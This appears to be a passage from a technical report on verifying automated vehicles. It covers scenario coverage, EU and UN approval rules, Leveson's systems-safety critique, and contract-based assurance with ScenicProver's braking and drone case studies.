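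The recordings must also resemble future driving. If all 10,000 encounters come from dry German motorways, the 0.5% estimate does not apply to a snowy city. New kinds of vehicle and changes in people's behaviour can also make an old estimate too low. The encounters should be independent as well. Ten cut-ins in one traffic jam may make a category look common, although another day's drive might contain none.

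The estimate doesn't show what the unseen encounters are or how dangerous they would be. They could include both a deer standing beside the road and a lorry driving the wrong way.

Probability can also help decide what a manufacturer should have expected. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. De Gelder and colleagues' review describes a proposal to treat the parameter values that capture 99% of the fitted distribution as foreseeable. If engineers instead set a separate 99% range for each of ten independent parameters, about 9.6% of encounters, rather than 1%, have at least one value outside its range.

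### What the rules require

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, with amendments from March 2026) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It lists a minimum set of scenarios, including lane changes, turns, pedestrians crossing the road and motorway exits, which manufacturers must use where relevant to the design domain.

For cut-ins, the regulation defines which collisions the ego must avoid. If the ego is closing on the other vehicle at 60 km/h and all its passengers are seated and belted, it must avoid any collision that is more than 1.64 seconds away (a gap of about 27 m) when the other vehicle enters its lane. This applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The requirement is set by combinations of gap and speed, however rarely they occur.

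Manufacturers must add scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and must document how they generated them. They must also support their parameter values with evidence, such as driving data or accident research. For critical scenarios, the values shouldn't be limited to those already in databases. The regulation's examples of objects include debris lying in the lane, so following them would mean testing a mattress on the road, but not necessarily one falling off a lorry. The regulation sets no minimum percentage for coverage.

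It does suggest that an overall risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation might be acceptable. If the ego meets an unseen kind of encounter every ten hours, this target allows at most one in a million of these encounters to be fatal, even if everything else is perfectly safe.

For simulators, the European Commission requires evidence of credibility. Manufacturers must:

- justify why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test
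- identify the parameters that affect the results most
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and, depending on its size, add safety margins
- show that they explored the inputs widely enough to find combinations for which the simulator behaves unrealistically.

Coverage of parameter combinations is one permitted way to meet the last requirement. The manufacturer, not the regulation, sets the numerical accuracy thresholds. The approval authority reviews the documentation and may run physical tests.

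Manufacturers must also report how much the results of random models vary, and be able to repeat a run exactly. Fixing the random seed of a Scenic program reproduces the program's random choices, but not necessarily the ego's behavior. In the GoMentum study, simulations with identical settings still differed.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission's amendment of March 2026, adds test scenarios for automated valet parking. Under the existing small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year, and the Commission considers it appropriate to lift this limit for valet parking first. In one of the new scenarios, the tester places the smallest road user that the system can detect in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or near the top of a ramp. The tests cover the design domain using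 a list that experts wrote, without probabilities.

The UN forum approved two parallel sets of rules in June 2026. The first, provisionally numbered UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

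The other is Global Technical Regulation 26, which the forum adopted on 24 June, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) report in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. It doesn't take effect automatically in any country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country is expected to start the process of bringing the regulation into national law, but can give notice that it won't adopt the regulation.

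Regulation 185 is more explicit about coverage than the EU's rules. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph that requires manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD [operational design domain] coverage". Assessors must also check whether virtual, track and road tests together provide enough coverage to support the manufacturer's safety claims. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing these paragraphs, but the quoted wording is clear.

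The quoted paragraphs contain no numerical target, and Foretellix expects metrics and targets to vary between manufacturers. This fits the general approach of the UN rules, which rely more on safety management, documented safety arguments and monitoring after approval than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Two manufacturers could therefore both report 90% coverage and mean different things by it, so the assessor has to judge whether each one's measure is suitable.

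Assessors can also choose scenarios for their own confirmatory tests. These tests may be virtual if the simulation tools can run them, according to a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A draft guidance document covers simulator credibility in more detail. A revised version was due at a UN meeting in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

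The ISO 34502 family of standards provides a shared vocabulary for such arguments. ISO 34502 describes a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios and groups hazards by whether they affect perception, planning or control. ISO 34503, from 2023, classifies the conditions in a design domain, and ISO 34504, from 2024, defines tags for scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues suggest using these tags in their coverage formula. Another standard in the family describes how to turn scenarios into test cases. Its scope, as given in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, includes methods for evaluating how well test cases cover the requirements and the operational domain. A manufacturer that adopts the standard tags still has to decide how many scenarios each tag needs and justify that number to an assessor.

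## What scenario models contribute to component contracts and system guarantees

Test results and coverage figures usually describe a whole vehicle, so if a supplier updates the camera software, they no longer apply and the manufacturer has to repeat the tests. Contract-based design lets engineers reuse some of that work. They write a contract for each component, which pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee that holds when the assumption does. They check each component against its contract, then use the contracts to determine whether the whole system meets its safety specification.

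Critics object that safety depends on how components interact, so verifying each component separately cannot establish it. Contract designers reply that an explicit environment model, such as a Scenic program, lets the analysis include these interactions.

### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sets out the critics' case in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She distinguishes reliability, the probability that something meets its requirements, from safety, the absence of accidents. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

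One of her examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced spurious signals, which was normal for such legs. The software treated the signals as touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but nobody had required the software to ignore the leg sensors until the lander was within 40 m of the ground.

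Leveson traces nearly all serious software-related accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. She also cites a study of 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially hazardous errors arose mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. A proof that a component meets its requirements would not have revealed such errors.

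Her objection also applies to studying a system in parts. That method works if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole, no feedback loops connect the parts, and their interactions are simple. An autonomous car fails the second condition because it operates in a closed loop.

Probabilities can also mislead when they wrongly assume that failures are independent. In the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the refrigeration unit, vent scrubber, flare tower and water sprays all failed to provide protection. If each of four such devices is not working 5% of the time and the failures are independent, the probability that none works is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If the same budget cut disables all four, the probability can be as high as one in 20. Leveson attributes the Bhopal failures to shared causes of this kind.

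Critics accept some divisions of a system into parts. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) credits the safety of air traffic control to deliberate separation, in which controllers divide the airspace into sectors, limit handovers between them and keep aircraft far apart. Contracts also work best when components interact only through a few well-defined connections.

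In contract terms, the lander's software assumed that a signal from the legs always meant touchdown. Comparing its contract with the legs' contract would have exposed the conflict only if the legs' contract had mentioned the spurious signals. Otherwise, the two contracts would have appeared compatible, and the lander would still have crashed.

### A braking system as a set of contracts

ScenicProver (Vin et al., first published in November 2025 and since revised) combines contracts with Scenic's environment models. The user writes a Scenic program for the environment and divides the system into components. Unlike an ordinary Scenic behaviour, which can read or change anything in the simulated world, a component can use only the inputs, outputs, sensor values and actions that the user has declared for it. Its implementation may be readable code or a black box such as a neural network.

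A contract consists of two temporal-logic formulas about traces, an assumption A and a guarantee G. A trace satisfies the contract if

A ⇒ G,

which means that either G is true or A is false. In the main example, an automatic emergency braking system has to keep the ego more than 5 m from the car in front. Three contracts do most of the work:

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The measured distance is within 0.1 m of the true distance | Tests, plus a proof for some conditions |
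| Control | The car brakes fully if the measured distance is at most 0.1 m above a danger threshold | Proof |
| Brakes | Full braking slows the car by a fixed amount at each step until it stops | Assumed to hold in at least 99% of runs |

The extra 0.1 m in the control contract allows for the error in the perception contract. If the true distance is exactly at the threshold and the sensors read 0.1 m too high, the car still brakes. The control component also contains an ordinary throttle controller, but a safety filter overrides its commands when the car is too close, so the proof only has to cover the filter.

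A further proof shows that the component guarantees together keep the ego car more than 5 m from the other car. The proof assumes that the ego car starts from a standstill with enough room and that neither car exceeds certain limits on speed, acceleration and braking.

Suppose the car in front hits a lorry and stops almost instantly. Its deceleration exceeds the limit, so assumption A is false and the trace satisfies the contract even if the ego crashes. If traces satisfy the contract with probability at least p, and A is false with probability a, the guaranteed probability that the ego keeps its distance is only p − a. The value of a has to come from the Scenic program, which specifies how often the car in front brakes that hard.

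### Tests, proofs and assumptions as evidence

To test a contract, ScenicProver samples traces from the Scenic program, counts how many satisfy the contract and calculates a lower bound on the probability of satisfying it. If all n independent runs pass, the bound at confidence c is

p = (1 − c)^(1/n).

A system that satisfies its contract with probability p passes n runs in a row with probability pⁿ. The lower bound on p at confidence level c is the value for which pⁿ = 1 − c. For 1,000 passes at 99.9% confidence, the bound is 99.3%, so the results are still compatible with about seven failures per thousand runs. A bound of 99.99% would take about 69,000 runs without a failure.

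A proof gives a probability of 1 because it covers every possible trace. The user writes the proof in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. ScenicProver can translate only components that have no loops and use only arithmetic and a few functions such as minimum and maximum.

Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took a long time. For their second study, of a drone, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates each statement from the contracts and Lean checks the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. But Lean can't check whether a contract specifies the right behavior. If the Mars lander's engineers had proved that their software shut down the engines after every leg signal, the proof would have been correct.

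The user can also assume that a contract holds with a given probability and confidence, for example because a supplier has tested the component. ScenicProver lists every test, proof and assumption in an assurance case, a structured argument that a reviewer can follow from the system's guarantee to the evidence.

Vin and colleagues argue that after an update, engineers need to recheck only the components that changed. This is clearly true for proofs but less certain for tests, because ScenicProver's rules combine results that refer to the same distribution of traces, and every component in the loop can affect that distribution. If a new controller follows other cars more closely, the sensors work at distances that were rare in the old tests. The old test result for perception no longer applies automatically, even though the sensors are the same.

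### How the bounds combine

ScenicProver uses the program Pacti to calculate what several contracts guarantee together. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Rouquette, Pinto and Incer, 2024) had already applied Pacti to a spacecraft rendezvous and an aircraft's thermal management system.

If two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both do so with probability at least

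p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If one contract holds in at least 99% of runs and another in at least 98%, the rule gives at least 97% for both holding together. The first fails in at most 1% of runs and the second in at most 2%, so at least one of them fails in at most 3%. This is true however the failures are related, whereas multiplying the probabilities would require the failures to be independent. When every component has to work, the rule's bound is only slightly lower than the one obtained by assuming independence. For ten components at 99% each, it is 90% instead of 90.4%.

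ScenicProver assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so it can multiply their confidence levels. Two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at about 99.8%. The assumption matters little here, because adding the two 0.1% chances of error gives almost the same answer without assuming independence. A mistake that affects all the evidence is more serious. For example, if the Scenic program contains no snow, every test omits it, and the confidence levels do not account for the omission.

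Sometimes an engineer has a proof for some conditions and tests for the rest. For this case, Vin and colleagues introduce an operation called weak merge. Suppose the first contract applies when A₁ is true and holds there with probability at least p₁. The second holds with probability at least p₂ when A₁ is false. The merged contract then holds with probability at least

p₁ × P(A₁) + p₂ × (1 − P(A₁)).

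If a proof covers 40% of scenes and tests give 99% for the others, the result is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.99, or 99.4%. ScenicProver doesn't need the value of P(A₁). It samples scenes from the Scenic program, counts those in which A₁ is true as passes and simulates only the others. This saves time when the starting scene determines whether A₁ is true, for example because the weather stays the same throughout a run.

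The merged contract guarantees only that one of the two original guarantees holds. This does not weaken the guarantee in the case studies, because the proof and the tests concern the same one.

### Emergency braking with three sensors

The car in the braking study measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. Vin and colleagues simulated each sensor by adding errors to the true distance. The radar sometimes reads too high, more often if the car in front is narrow. The laser sometimes reads too low in conditions such as rain and snow. The camera has a small random error in all conditions.

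The study assumes that the radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 m if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide. The laser's manufacturer gives the same guarantee for weather without rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median of the three readings is also within 0.1 m of the true distance, because only the camera's reading can be off by more than that. At least two readings would have to be too high for the median to be too high, or too low for it to be too low.

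This argument covered about 35% of the scenes, so ScenicProver could spend its whole testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, the results were:

| Method | Runs simulated | Runs with an error above 0.1 m | Scenes counted without simulation | Bound for perception | Bound for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 3,594 | 220 | 0 | 92.55% | 91.55% |
| Tests and sensor guarantees | 3,643 | 197 | 1,876 | 95.59% | 94.59% |

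Both final bounds have a confidence of 99.8%. With the sensor guarantees, ScenicProver got a better bound in 15 minutes than the tests alone produced in eight hours.

The assurance case shows that the tests in the first row checked only the perception contract, although Vin and colleagues describe them as testing the whole system. ScenicProver then subtracted one percentage point to account for the assumption that the brakes work in 99% of runs. The experiment therefore measures how much the sensor guarantees help, but not whether contracts do better than a direct test of the 5 m rule. A direct test might have given a higher bound than 94.59%, because a distance reading that is wrong by 0.15 m will often cause no violation.

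### A drone in the wind

The second study did test the whole system. A simulated drone flies along a wall and must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor. It must also move closer if it is far from either, so it can't satisfy the contract by hovering at a safe distance. The drone estimates its position in two ways, from satellite signals and by tracking ground features with a camera. For each surface, a median filter combines the two resulting distances with its own previous output.

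Vin and colleagues assumed three contracts for a drone. The first limits the satellite receiver's error to 0.3 m when reception is good, though occasional readings are much worse when it is poor. The second sets the same limit for the camera method in winds of up to 6 m/s. The third limits how far the drone's movements can differ from its commands when the crosswind is at most 5 m/s and the vertical wind at most 2 m/s. The researchers used Lean proofs for the median filter and the controllers. Together, the contracts covered 53% of the scenes.

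In eight hours, ordinary testing completed 1,752 runs without a violation, which gives a lower bound of 99.61%, at 99.9% confidence, on the probability that a run has no violation. With contracts, ScenicProver simulated 1,738 runs outside the conditions the contracts covered, again without a violation, and counted another 1,980 scenes within those conditions as passes. This raised the bound to 99.81%. At this simulation speed, ordinary testing would need about 13 days to reach 99.99%.

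The drone never failed in either set of tests, so the higher bound comes entirely from the 1,980 scenes that ScenicProver counted as passes without simulating them. These passes depend on the three assumed contracts, which ScenicProver treated as certain. If the assumptions were wrong in about 0.4% of the covered scenes, and the drone violated its contract each time, the advantage would disappear. Ruling out such an error rate at 99.9% confidence would take about 1,700 trials without a failure. Someone still has to run these trials, although a sensor manufacturer could run them once for many customers.

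The study also supports the contract designers' reply to the critics. Strong wind makes the drone estimate its position and follow commands less accurately. Separate tests of the sensors and motors could miss the danger of both problems occurring together. In the simulation, the same wind affects both, so runs outside the covered conditions include the combination.

Vin and colleagues claim that the test-based bounds are sound only for the simulated system. If the total variation distance between simulated and real traces were 1%, the drone's bound would fall from 99.81% in simulation to 98.81% in reality. This loss would be five times the gain from using contracts.

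### A weakness that two sensors share

A median filter is a good test of the dispute, because its benefit depends on how the sensors' errors are related. Suppose each of three sensors reads far too high in 1% of scenes. The median is far too high only if at least two sensors are. If the errors are independent, this happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³,

or about 0.03%.

Now suppose that 0.5% of scenes contain an unlit black trailer, which neither the laser nor the camera detects, so both report the distance to something behind it. The median is then wrong in slightly more than 0.5% of scenes, about 17 times as often as before. Each sensor's error rate can still be 1%, with the trailer causing half of the laser's and the camera's errors. Testing the three sensors separately would therefore give the same error rates with or without the shared weakness.

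ScenicProver's rule for combining contracts avoids the false figure of 0.03%. If two sensors are each right in 99% of scenes, the rule concludes that both are right in at least 98%. The median of the three sensors is right whenever those two are, so it is also right in at least 98% of scenes. This guarantee is safe, but weaker than the 99% for one sensor alone. To show that the extra sensors help, engineers need evidence about how often the sensors fail together, which they can get by testing all three in the same scenes.

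A Scenic program can generate those scenes. If it includes the trailer at the right frequency, and the simulated laser and camera both miss it, 1,000 runs will contain about five failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is 0.7%. If the program omits the trailer, or the simulated sensors always detect it, even a million runs won't reveal the problem.

The braking study's sensor models have a gap of this kind. Snow affects the laser but not the camera, and a narrow car affects only the radar. A narrow car in snow can cause errors in two sensors at once, but the radar then reads too high and the laser too low, so the median is the camera's reading. No condition in the models makes two sensors err in the same direction, so the tests can't show how the braking system would handle that.

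Leveson describes an accident in a US Air Force system that had two relief valves. The operator was supposed to open the second valve if the first failed. The indicator light for the first valve was wired to detect only whether the valve had power, so it showed the valve as open when it was still closed. The operator therefore didn't open the second valve, and the system exploded. A detailed risk assessment had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but it did not cover the light's wiring.

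### Finding what the contracts leave out

Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA, can help engineers find missing assumptions. They start with the ways a control action could be dangerous, such as braking too late, and then look for causes throughout the system. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (2024) uses STPA to write contracts. If poor information about the surroundings could lead to a dangerous decision, the engineers add an assumption about that information to the decision component's contract and a matching guarantee to the contract of the component that supplies it. For the black trailer, this could lead to a requirement that the sensors detect unlit objects at night, and to a scenario that tests it.

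Engineers who know what the whole system must do and what its existing components guarantee can also calculate the requirement for the remaining component, using an operation called the quotient. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) tested this on a mobile robot that has to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker. One design for the remaining component had passed tests that checked only whether the robot completed its mission. In a harder set of simulations, the robot with this design broke the distance rule in 6 of 22 runs and came within 0.14 m of the worker. The environment assumption held in those runs, and every existing component met its guarantee.

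That result supports Leveson's point that a system can be unsafe even when all its parts meet their requirements. But the contracts also provided a fix, since the design that the researchers selected using the calculated requirement stayed more than 1.4 m from the worker under the same conditions. That design also passed all 30 standard runs, though by the formula for tests without failures, its violation rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

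The first design failed when the existing components were close to the limits of their contracts. The robot's estimate of its own position was as wrong as its contract allowed, and its estimate of the worker's position was nearly as wrong as that estimate's contract allowed. A Scenic program that draws both errors independently from narrow normal distributions would rarely produce this combination, so VerifAI's search is a better way to look for it.
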